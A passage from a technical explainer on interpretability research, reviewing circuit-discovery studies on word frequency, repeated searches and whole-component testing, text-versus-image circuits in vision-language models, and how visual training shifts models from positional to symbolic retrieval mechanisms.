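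The models reached an answer later for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled about 61% to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones. The models could still have used the same route for both.

The researchers repeated the main tests on a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" when a nearby noun agrees with the wrong one. The circuits again transferred well between bands. But the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, as they had been for copying, so the size difference may be specific to that task.

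### Repeated searches

Circuits also varied when the band stayed the same. In the smallest model, 68% to 73% of the connections appeared in all three searches of a band, compared with only 21% to 27% in the largest. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the test prompts from another search as on its own, with accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original.

This variation is large enough to be mistaken for a difference between conditions. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, while two from different bands had an average of 0.366. Two searches on rare words would therefore differ nearly as much as one on rare words and one on common words. A researcher who ran only one search per band would see that most connections differed and might wrongly conclude that frequency was the cause.

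Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. In their study, keeping only the connections found by most searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repeated searches require considerable computing, and finding the study's 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

### Whole components and single connections

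Researchers can easily miss these differences if they test whole components. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and a circuit includes only one of these connections. A test of single connections ablates the other 49, but a test of whole components keeps all 50 because the head is in the circuit. The 49 connections outside the circuit can then help produce the answer, and their contribution is wrongly counted as the circuit's.

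The connections shared by all five conditions gave the largest model an accuracy of about 12% when tested alone. Testing the whole components they came from raised this to about 97%, a gain of 85 percentage points. The gain in the smallest model was 22 points.

Testing whole components, as Wang and colleagues did with 26 heads in GPT-2 small, is appropriate if the claim is only that those components are enough to produce the behaviour. Such a test can't show how the components are connected, and it can make two different circuits look equally complete because it restores the connections that each one lacks.

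### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary and sufficient for a task and still reveal little about how the model does that particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose two further requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on different examples of the task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

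Researchers studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of the model's parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of the examples.

When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the parts selected for a single example. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of estimating importance, the difference was 5.4 points.

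The results for individual neurons were almost the reverse. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but the circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example.

MLP layers explain much of this contrast. They made up over 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models under the first method, and the same layers appeared for most tasks. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer in quite different ways. We learn little about how a model does addition by finding that it needs a particular MLP layer, if it also needs that layer for most other tasks.

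The low figure for neurons is harder to interpret because different neurons may do the same job and the estimates of importance are noisy. It therefore doesn't show that the model uses a new mechanism for each example. The two methods of estimating importance also often disagreed. At the level of heads and layers, their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Changing the method can therefore change a circuit more than changing the task does.

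A circuit can also be consistent without being important. For questions about Boolean logic, the circuits of heads and layers were highly consistent, but removing them did only slightly more harm than removing the same number of random heads and layers.

### Evidence of a different mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to check whether their tests would detect two mechanisms in a model that had both. The training task had two rules, and the first token of the prompt determined which one applied. The model had to either find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

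Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP layers did the opposite. The researchers therefore had independent evidence of two mechanisms before they searched for any circuits. They then applied the same search and the same tests as before:

| | Frequency bands | Two rules |
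|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Gain on the other conditions, as a share of the gain on the circuit's own | 81% to 97% | −6% |

Circuits for one rule were almost perfect on that rule. On the other rule, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when the difference is this clear, but they might not detect two mechanisms that developed naturally in a large model and share many components.

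The contrast gives a standard for other studies. Circuits from different conditions should differ much more than circuits from repeated searches of the same condition, and each should fail on the other condition's inputs. Failure in only one direction is ambiguous, as in Rai and colleagues' comparisons.

Swapping internal states can provide separate evidence, because it doesn't depend on which connections a search selected. If two kinds of input use the same intermediate information, a state from one should work in the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the prompts came from the same band.

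That result is weaker than it looks because it comes from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models and fairly late in the other two. By then, the state probably contained the finished answer, so swapping it would transfer the answer regardless of which mechanism had produced it. Swapping states at a layer where the model has determined what to retrieve but has not yet retrieved it, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for lists, would be more informative.

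None of these comparisons shows whether a model has a spare route for the same input. Testing this requires removing one circuit from the full model and checking whether the behaviour survives. In the copying task, the searches found many different circuits, but removing any one of the 75 left no working alternative. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and below 0.5% for the other six.

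## The same question asked in text and in an image

A model may use much the same mechanism to copy common and rare words, but replacing text with an image changes the input far more than replacing a common word with a rare one. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can count the bananas in a written list or in a picture. If it uses different components for the two versions, a component that is necessary for one may have no effect on the other.

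### How an image enters the model

Most vision-language models turn an image into vectors that the language layers can process alongside words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual steps:

1. A vision encoder, a separate network trained on images, divides the image into small squares called patches and computes vectors that represent them.
2. A projector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors to the size of the language model's residual stream.
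3. The model places the results, called visual tokens, in the same sequence as the vectors for the words. Its layers then process the whole sequence.

Google's Gemma-3-4B resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into 4,096 patches, and pools these into 256 visual tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

Some models instead use an image tokeniser, which represents an image as a series of entries from a fixed vocabulary, much as a text tokeniser does for a sentence. Others keep the image out of the sequence and add attention blocks that read the encoder's output directly.

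The language layers can make some use of visual tokens without any training on images. Krojer and colleagues paired each of three language models with each of three image encoders and trained only the projectors between them. An AI judge gave the nine models' image captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a standard vision-language model. Most developers also train the language layers on images, which can change how the model handles text.

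### Five tasks in two forms

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the circuits for text and images within the same model. They wrote five tasks in two forms and tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma-3-12B had these accuracies:

| Task | Text version | Image version | Accuracy on text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of objects | A picture of objects | 89.3% | 73.4% |
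| Arithmetic | A written calculation | A picture of the calculation | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Colour by position | A description of four objects in a row | A picture of the objects | 76.1% | 46.0% |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture of the scene | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Accuracy was higher with text than with images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were in Pixtral, which counted objects correctly in 66.1% of images but 49.3% of lists, and did slightly better with images at naming a colour by position.

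To find a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with another of the same task and modality but a different answer. They then estimated how much the margin would change if a component took its activation from the other prompt:

estimated effect = |(other activation − original activation) × average gradient of the margin|

The gradient measures how sensitive the margin is to a small change in the activation, and they averaged it over five points between the two inputs. They treated each attention head or MLP neuron at each token position as a separate component. Starting with the highest-scoring components, they looked for the smallest circuit whose faithfulness stayed above 0.8 when they replaced all activations outside it with those from the other prompt.

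The paper reports that circuits contain on average 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, although the individual circuits in its table average about 5% and 13%. An image circuit can be larger just because an image usually has more tokens and the same head is counted separately at each token.

Nikankin and colleagues then divided each circuit into three parts: components at the data (the text or image that the question is about), at the question, and at the last token. They measured overlap on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from random circuits of the same sizes and 1 means that the circuits are identical:

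| Position | Average overlap between the text and image circuits |
|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 |
| Question | 12% |
| Last token | 38% |

The overlap at the question is low even though its tokens are the same in both versions, apart from an occasional word such as "sequence" or "image". Attention heads at those tokens also bring in information from the data, so the vectors there can differ after the first layer, and different components may respond to them.

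Even repeated searches on the same kind of input can return quite different circuits, so an overlap of 12% doesn't by itself show that the model processes the question in two ways.

### Exchanging parts of the circuits

A better test is whether part of one circuit can replace the corresponding part of the other. To test this for the question tokens, Nikankin and colleagues ran a text prompt, keeping the image circuit's components at the question tokens and the text circuit's components at the data tokens and the last token. They ablated everything else and measured faithfulness, then repeated the test on an image prompt with the two circuits swapped.

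Swapping the components at the question or at the last token made little difference to faithfulness, but swapping those at the data reduced it to about the level of random replacements.

The components that the image circuit uses at the question are also enough for the text version, although most of them aren't in the text circuit. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components can perform the same function, which they call a form of redundancy. If so, ablating only the text circuit's components at the question might leave a text answer unchanged. But they swapped the components with the rest of the network ablated, and didn't report removing the text circuit's question components from the full model. The few components that both circuits share could also account for most of the result. Swapping only the unshared components would test this.

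They also conclude that the components at the data tokens perform completely different functions, but the experiment doesn't establish this. One set could recognise bananas from words and another from image patches, and both could pass the same count to the question tokens. Neither set could replace the other, because each needs its own kind of input.

### Feeding later image representations back

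The timing of this processing may explain some of the gap in accuracy. An attention head in layer 10 can read only what the visual tokens contain after layer 9. If the model does not recognise a banana until layer 20, a mechanism in layer 10 that could have counted it has already run.

Nikankin and colleagues compared each visual token with the text tokens from the matching prompt at the same layer. The similarity rose gradually through the network, and was often highest after later tokens had already read much of the information from the image. To make the later representations available sooner, they used a method called back-patching:

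1. Run the model on an image and question, and store the visual tokens' vectors from a later layer.
2. Run it again on the same input, but overwrite the visual tokens at an earlier layer with the stored vectors.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally.

The researchers sometimes copied three or five adjacent layers. For counting in Gemma, the best result came from copying the three layers centred on layer 36 to the three centred on layer 5.

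On average, back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. Sentiment in Pixtral improved by 17.8 points, and without that case the average gain would have been about 3.7. Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

The gains suggest that useful visual information can arrive too late for the layers that could use it. But back-patching also sends the visual tokens through some layers twice, so extra computation could explain the improvement. As a control, back-patching was also applied to the text prompts, and the gains were smaller in roughly 79% of cases. Accuracy on text was often so high that it had little room to rise, which weakens this control. The main results also come from the best of many combinations of layers, and this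 selection can make a gain look larger than it would be on new questions.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found that back-patching helped little in three models from the LLaVA family. They asked questions about people, places and things shown in photographs. They used only questions that the LLaVA model got wrong but the original text-only language model got right when given the name. Back-patching corrected 13% of the answers. Copying early MLP outputs from the text-only model into selected positions corrected 35%, compared with 16% for random positions. For factual recall, the missing step therefore seems to be partly in the early MLP layers, and back-patching doesn't supply it.

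Visual tokens may be meaningful from the start, even if they come to resemble text too late. Krojer and colleagues compared them with text representations from the same layer and from other layers. Even at the input, visual tokens were most similar to text representations from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. Comparing only within the same layer can therefore understate how much early visual tokens resemble language. The early layers may receive meaningful information in a form that rarely occurs there when the model processes text, although Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the models use it.

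Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, offer weaker evidence that the information is present early. In PaliGemma-3B, replacing late activations at the visual tokens with early ones from the same run barely changed the output, while doing the same at the text tokens changed it drastically. They conclude that visual representations change little between layers. However, the output could also have stayed the same because the model had already extracted the necessary information from the visual tokens. The comparison with text is also unfair, because the text positions included the last token, where overwriting late activations directly destroys the prediction. The study used only 100 to 200 samples per experiment.

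### Tracing features from an image to an answer

Components such as heads and neurons don't reveal much about what the model represents at each step. Yang and colleagues therefore adapted the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues to images, training a substitute network for each MLP layer of Gemma-3-4B. To interpret a feature in these networks, they looked at the images and text that activated it most.

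Features that represented both what something looks like and what it means occurred mainly from about layer 20 onward in the 34-layer model. Earlier features mostly responded to either text or images, although some features for written digits combined the two sooner.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet" to complete. They suppressed visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the output then changed to Earth. This shows that the features can control the answer, as did the swap of "Texas" features for "California" ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but neither experiment shows that the original features were necessary.

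When the model was given a picture of a simple addition, such as 1 + 2, its middle layers contained visual features for the answer, the numeral 3. Features for mathematical operations appeared somewhat later. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the calculation with visual features, but they acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish features that help calculate an answer from features that only represent it.

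The features also varied between images. Yang and colleagues found features that respond to groups of three objects. But when they showed the model a hand with six fingers, they found no feature for six. Instead, a visual feature for hands activated features for the number five, and the model answered "5". So a counting feature could matter for one picture and be inactive for another, even when the question for both is "How many?"

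These graphs cover one model and a few hand-picked examples, with little quantitative testing. The image features were often hard to interpret, and many were near-duplicates. The researchers also intervened on a version of the model in which the substitute networks replaced the MLP layers, so the original model might respond differently.

### Necessary for text, idle for images

Factual recall gives the clearest reason to test text and images separately. Venhoff and colleagues estimated which layers mattered when text-only language models recalled a fact about a named person, place or thing. They found that early layers mattered at the tokens of the name, and middle-to-late layers mattered at the last token. When an image replaced the name in LLaVA models built from these language models, the middle-to-late layers still mattered at the last token, but the early MLP layers contributed little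 at the visual tokens.

This comparison changed the model's weights as well as the modality, because training had altered the language layers in LLaVA. It also estimated importance without testing necessity by ablation. Still, the results suggest that ablating early MLP layers at the name could make a text answer fail, while ablating the same layers at the visual tokens might leave an image answer unchanged. If the image answer survived, that wouldn't mean the model had a backup for recalling facts from text.

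This difference probably doesn't appear in every vision-language model. Venhoff and colleagues found both places active for images in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the text and image circuits at the data positions in Gemma-3-12B. These results are compatible because Venhoff and colleagues examined whole attention and MLP layers, while Nikankin and colleagues examined individual heads and neurons. The text and image versions of a question could both need the same MLP layer but use different neurons within it.

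Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used 12 methods to select sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, each based on how much attention the heads paid to a relevant part of an image. They stopped each set from attending to the image in four-option questions about photographs. For the two sets chosen by attention from the words of requests such as "Find the truck", this reduced the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points more than it did with an unrelated image. That difference was close to zero for random heads from the same layers, and no larger for the sets chosen by attention from the last token. So two sets of "visual heads" can differ greatly in how much they affect the probability of the right answer, and a clear fall in that probability doesn't show that the answer changes.

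A fair comparison between text and image also has to account for the margins, because a component that contributes equally to both versions may be necessary only for the one with the smaller margin. Removing a component that contributes only to the text version might leave both answers correct, in which case the difference between the versions would appear only in the margins.

Replacement values should come from the same modality, as they did in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, because a neuron's average activation on text may be far from any value it takes on visual tokens.

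## How training on images changes the way a model handles text

Training a language model's layers on images may change the route by which the model answers even text-only questions. It may no longer need some components that were necessary before, and may now depend on others that previously made no difference.

### Finding facts in long texts

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only Qwen models with vision-language models from the same generation. The models had to find a fact in a long text, with no image. In the simpler task, the text was a series of statements such as "John lives in Mumbai", and the models had to say where John lives. In the harder task, the text also stated which food each person likes, and the models had to say where the person who likes oranges lives.

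The vision-language models generally did better, and their advantage was larger on the harder task. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 62.6%. The advantage is surprising because developers add visual training to teach a model to use images.

Released models differ in many ways, so the researchers looked for the same effect in a small transformer that they trained themselves.

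### The coloured-shapes task

Each prompt has a list that pairs colours with shapes, a list that pairs shapes with items, and a question that names a colour. The model has to give the item that goes with the colour. For example:

- First list: red circle, green triangle
- Second list: triangle, item b; circle, item a
- Question: red
- Answer: item a

The model has to connect colours with items through the shape, because no list pairs them directly. A picture of the coloured shapes can replace the first list without changing the rest of the task.

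Buzeta and colleagues first trained a 12-layer transformer on text prompts with up to eight coloured shapes. They shuffled both lists so that the model could not memorise where the answer would be. It learned to answer these prompts perfectly, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged only 37.2%. Training then continued in five stages:

1. Noise: the researchers inserted 100 filler tokens between neighbouring pairs in the first list. No attention head could read them, but they spread the pairs over a wider range of positions.
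2. Grounding: the model learned to name the shape paired with a colour, or the colour paired with a shape, still from text.
3. Images: pictures replaced the first list. An image encoder whose weights stayed fixed supplied the visual tokens.
4. Mixture: 20% of the prompts used images and 80% used only text.
5. Text: the model returned to text prompts with the full set of 216 colours and 216 shapes.

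The models had these average accuracies on text lists with more than eight pairs:

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text, then noise | 57.5% |
| Text, then all five stages | 69.5% |
| Text, then all five stages, then noise again | 83.6% |

The noise stage tests whether the improvement comes from training on later token positions. An image can take up 196 tokens, so words appear at much later positions in image training than in training on short lists. Noise alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, to 57.5%, so part of the improvement can come from exposure to those positions. Buzeta and colleagues conclude that images add something more, since accuracy with images was higher, at 69.5%.

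The paper's appendix complicates this comparison because the model with 69.5% accuracy had already received noise training, which was a prerequisite for the image stage. The later stages added 12 points to the 57.5%, not 32 points to the 37.2%. The standard errors of the two averages are 6.8 and 3.3 points, so the 12-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Comparing the two models that finished with noise training, at 57.5% and 83.6%, gives stronger evidence.

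Even that difference may not come entirely from images. The model also went through the grounding stage and more training on text, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model with those stages but without images. Grounding is a plausible cause because it directly teaches the model to connect a colour with its shape.

The paper is also unclear about list lengths. It states that no training prompt had more than eight coloured shapes, but the appendix describes a stage that increased the context's capacity to 32 items. The figure of 32 may refer to the number of different item labels.

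### From position to content

Buzeta and colleagues tested how the models found the answer using a patching test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which positional and symbolic mechanisms would produce different outputs. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position. Noise training made it slightly more symbolic, but position still dominated. After image training, the model mainly used a symbolic mechanism, even though the test prompts contained only text.

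The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens and trained probes to find out what information each token carried. They identified three circuits:

| Step | Positional circuit | Symbolic circuit, matching colours | Symbolic circuit, matching shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shape in the first list picks up | Nothing about its colour | Its colour | Its colour |
| The colour in the question picks up | Its place in the first list | Nothing more | The shape that has this colour |
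| Each item in the second list picks up | Its shape's place in the first list | Its shape's colour | Its shape |
| The last token looks for an item with | The same place | The same colour | The same shape |

In the example, the positional circuit finds that red is in the first pair. It separately finds that the circle is in the first pair and attaches that number to item a. At the last token, the model matches the two numbers, so no vector has to represent a red circle. This works as long as the model can represent the pair's position, but a model trained on inputs with at most eight pairs may have no reliable representation of the fifteenth. The symbolic circuits match colours or shapes instead, so they don't need to number the pairs.

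All four text-only models used the positional circuit. The image-trained models used a symbolic circuit with all three image encoders. Whether they matched colours or shapes depended on the encoder and on the random starting point of training. The researchers started training 12 of these models and left one out of the average accuracy because its training failed.

These differences change the result of an ablation that blocks attention from each shape in the first list to the colour next to it. This attention was essential to the answer in the image-trained models, but no attention between colours and shapes was critical in the text-only model. A researcher who tested only the text-only model would correctly find the connection unnecessary there, but would be wrong to assume the same after image training.

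The two symbolic circuits also differ from each other. Attention from the question to the shapes in the first list is critical in the circuit that matches shapes, but not in the one that matches colours. Two models can therefore go through the same stages of training and do the same task but depend on different connections.

The positional route may still contribute, because the patching test shows only which mechanism has more influence. But blocking the symbolic connections lowered accuracy, so any remaining positional route could not fully replace them.

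### Why images make position a poor cue

In a text list, each pair has a position number that the model can use to connect its colour with its item. A picture has no natural first or second shape. The red circle can appear anywhere, and its location doesn't affect the answer. A shape may also cover several visual tokens, so the model can't count shapes by counting tokens. Buzeta and colleagues propose that this forces the model to match content instead. Once it can do that, returning to counting offers little advantage when the lists are text again.

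They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't isolate it. A model could still use position in a picture by finding which visual token contains red and which contains a circle, then matching the two locations. Another possible cause is that the encoder already represents colour and shape together in the vector for one patch of the image, so the model would learn to look for both properties in the same place. Training on pictures with the shapes in fixed slots, numbered from left to right, could help separate these explanations. If the positional circuit survived, the varying locations would be the likely cause of the change.

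### The released Qwen models

Buzeta and colleagues also applied the patching test to the Qwen models. At the layer where patching had the largest effect, they divided the strength of the symbolic mechanism by that of the positional one:

| Generation | Text-only model | Vision-language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | 0.116 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | 0.064 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | 0.644 |

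The ratio of symbolic to positional is higher in each vision-language model than in its text-only counterpart, but every text-only model was already more symbolic than positional. If we count only these two mechanisms, the symbolic share rises from about 65% to 71% in Qwen 3, and only from 55% to 56% in Qwen 2.5. These increases are much smaller than the near-complete switch in the small transformer. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that ordinary language is too irregular for a model to rely on position alone, so large language models develop a mixture of both mechanisms before any training on images.

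Training on images may not be the main reason for the differences in the table. The text-only Qwen 3 model has a higher ratio than the vision-language models of both earlier generations, so something other than visual training can have a larger effect. The two models in a pair may also differ in their training text, the length of their training documents, and how they were trained to follow instructions. More training on long documents could improve retrieval by itself. For Qwen 3, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B with an "Instruct" vision-language model, so the two may be different types of release.

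A better comparison would be between two copies of one language model trained for the same length of time on the same text, with images added for only one of them. The Qwen results are consistent with the small experiment, but without this comparison they can't show that images caused the change.

Buzeta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on images improved or damaged performance on text, depending on the language model, and sometimes made mathematical reasoning worse.

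### Removing the direction between text and images

Retrieval from a list is a narrow task. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also use vision-shaped representations when they reason about space in words. They call a representation "vision-shaped" if visual training introduced or strengthened it, which does not imply that the model forms a mental picture.

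They tested ten vision-language models. For each one, they subtracted the average vector for images from the average vector for text and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. While the model answered a text-only question, they changed the activation h to

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this erases the direction completely. Smaller values erase part of it.

Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles text and images as one sequence of tokens, gave the clearest contrast. The navigation task describes a series of movements and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. The logical expressions task asks for the value of an expression made of words such as "true", "false" and "not". Erasing the direction after layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6, a gap of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions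 produced an effect as large in the early layers.

The direction clearly affects the model's answers, but the fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Chameleon started below that, at 42.0%, and fell to about 14%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that on such tasks part of a change can come from a shift in which answers the model tends to give, rather than from worse reasoning. The fall was also smaller in another experiment with the same removal at the same layer, where accuracy started at 47.2% and dropped by 13.2 points.

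### Whether visual training created the direction

If visual training introduced the direction, removing it from a comparable text-only model should have little effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, which lowered accuracy on navigation by 2.0 points. The same removal across the early layers of Chameleon lowered accuracy by 27.2 points. They conclude that visual training introduced Chameleon's dependence on the direction.

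This is weak evidence, because Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on text and images together rather than adding visual training to LLaMA-7B. Two networks trained separately can store the same information along different directions, so a direction from Chameleon would probably correspond to nothing in LLaMA-7B, even if LLaMA-7B had an equivalent direction of its own. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect transfers between unrelated models to have no effect by default.

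The Qwen comparison is more informative because its models are related. Removing a direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B produced a gap of 18.5 points between the spatial and control tasks, so the text-only model used something along this direction without visual training. Removing a direction found in Qwen3-VL-8B produced a gap of about 34 points in its text-only relative and 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B itself. This removal also lowered accuracy on all tasks by about 5 points in the text-only model, but it did not affect the control task in Qwen3-VL-8B.

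Zhang and colleagues describe this as visual training amplifying and purifying an existing structure. The Qwen 3 figures support the claim that the effect became more selective, but not that it became larger. Qwen 3's developers also haven't fully disclosed its training data, so its text-only version is a less certain baseline than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Different directions and different doses

Zhang and colleagues didn't test all ten models the same way. For Chameleon-7B, they computed the direction from the table of vectors that represent individual tokens. A direction computed this way had almost no effect in Emu3, so they used activations from inside the network instead. In Janus-Pro, two attempts failed before a third worked. In Chameleon-30B, seven methods showed no effect along the direction between text and images. A later version, which passed real images through the model, produced a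 gap of 33.2 points.

There are good reasons to compute the direction differently in models that process images differently, but trying several methods and keeping one that works makes a positive result easier to obtain and effect sizes hard to compare. In Qwen3-VL-8B, using photographs instead of random pixels to find the direction raised the gap from 30.0 to 79.3 points, even though the two directions were almost identical.

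The researchers also adjusted the strength of the removal in some models. In Liquid, a vision-language model built from a text-only one, they tried removing the direction from seven neighbouring layers:

| Strength (α) | Change in navigation accuracy | Gap between the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −10.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.55 | −46.0 points | 40.0 points |
| 1.00 | −54.4 points | About 0, because both tasks failed |

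A small change in strength therefore turns a weak result into a dramatic one. Zhang and colleagues used a single layer for Liquid's main result, which avoids this jump. They also checked their choice of strength by picking it on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. The effects remained in Emu3 and Janus-Pro, but Liquid was still sensitive to the exact strength. For six of the ten models, the researchers used complete removal, so the strength did not need adjusting.

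Removing the direction may also delete a constant signal, as zero ablation does. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, about half of the squared length of the activations in the relevant layers lay along the direction for image generation. Most of this was an average offset present regardless of the input. After the researchers subtracted the average, only 0.4% to 3.2% remained. Mean ablation along the direction would therefore be a better test of whether the varying part matters. Removing the direction also lowered BAGEL's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points, so the damage was not limited to spatial reasoning.

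The most convincing spatial results come from perspective-taking questions in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Removing the direction lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easy set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on a hard one. The model still gave complete answers almost every time, and removing random directions changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

Even so, the model also uses the direction for questions that aren't about space. Removing it lowered accuracy from 96% to 44% when the model had to track objects that changed colour 12 times. In the 32-billion-parameter version, removing it lowered accuracy from 100% to 29% on questions about the colours and materials of objects in a written scene, with no spatial relations. These tests show that vision-language models can depend on the direction for text-only questions. Measuring how much of that dependence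 came from training on images would require testing the matching text-only models on the same questions.

### Comparing features before and after

Another approach is to look for individual features that changed. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) compared the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B with LLaVA-More, a vision-language model built from it. They took sparse autoencoders trained on the language model and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. Each feature started from its old decoder direction, so they could measure how far that direction turned.

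They called a feature "adapted" if it was active on visual inputs and its direction was among the 25% that had turned the most. About 5% of more than a million features qualified. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, applied the same definition to three families of models and found that about 5% of features were adapted in LLaVA-More, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5.

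These percentages show what share of the features that turned most are also active on images. They don't measure how much of a model changed, because the 25% cut-off is relative, and a quarter of the features would pass it even if all of them had hardly turned.

How far the directions turned is more informative. When Naghashyar and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on text tokens, the directions stayed close to those of the original language model in every layer. When they used visual tokens, the directions in early layers turned a lot. This suggests that LLaVA-More kept most of the language model's features for text, but that those features don't describe visual tokens well in early layers.

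The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The text version was trained on 3.2 million tokens and the image version on 28.4 million, so the text directions had less training in which to turn. The text tokens also came from questions about images. These questions follow the visual tokens and can carry information from them. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison on text without images to find out how visual training changes text-only processing.

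Batra and colleagues tested whether the adapted features affect the model's answers. They selected features that were more active on spatial questions, then erased one feature's direction at a time from the text tokens in every layer. Erasing the top features lowered accuracy on related questions about spatial relations in images by 6% to 31%. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%. They tested each feature on questions chosen from the examples that activated it most, so accuracy would probably fall less on randomly selected spatial questions.

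All of these questions came with images, so the results show that the features matter for visual questions but don't show that the models began to use them for text-only ones.

A change in a feature's direction can also make an old ablation incomplete. Suppose the original model represents "left of" along a direction u, and after training it uses a direction w. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If an activation in the new model equals w, erasing u gives

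w′ = w − 0.6u

The dot product of w′ with w is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the new model can still read 64% of the feature's original strength. If its answer stays the same, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature is no longer needed. The ablation has to use the new model's direction.

### Training that strengthens an existing route

Further training can also improve a route without replacing it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it keep track of which object is in which box. All of them used the same circuit, which tracks the position of the right object. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled this positional information better.

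Other kinds of training also seem to leave much of a model unchanged. Naghashyar and colleagues cite a 2024 result that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model still largely work on a fine-tuned version, which implies that fine-tuning preserves most features. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on self-repair, later components responded to ablations in similar ways before and after instruction tuning.

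Strengthening a route and replacing it can both improve a model's answers, but they have different consequences for ablation. In this invented example, two mechanisms contribute to the margin, everything else subtracts 2, and nothing compensates for an ablation:

| Version of the model | Positional mechanism adds | Symbolic mechanism adds | Intact margin | Margin without positional | Margin without symbolic |
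|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| After training that strengthens the old route | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| After training that shifts to the other route | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

All three versions give the right answer, and both trained versions have a larger margin than the original. The positional mechanism is necessary in the first two but not in the third, where the symbolic mechanism has become necessary instead. Accuracy on ordinary questions can't show which change occurred. Testing on longer lists may give a clue, as it did in the coloured-shapes task, but only a new ablation shows whether the old mechanism is still necessary.

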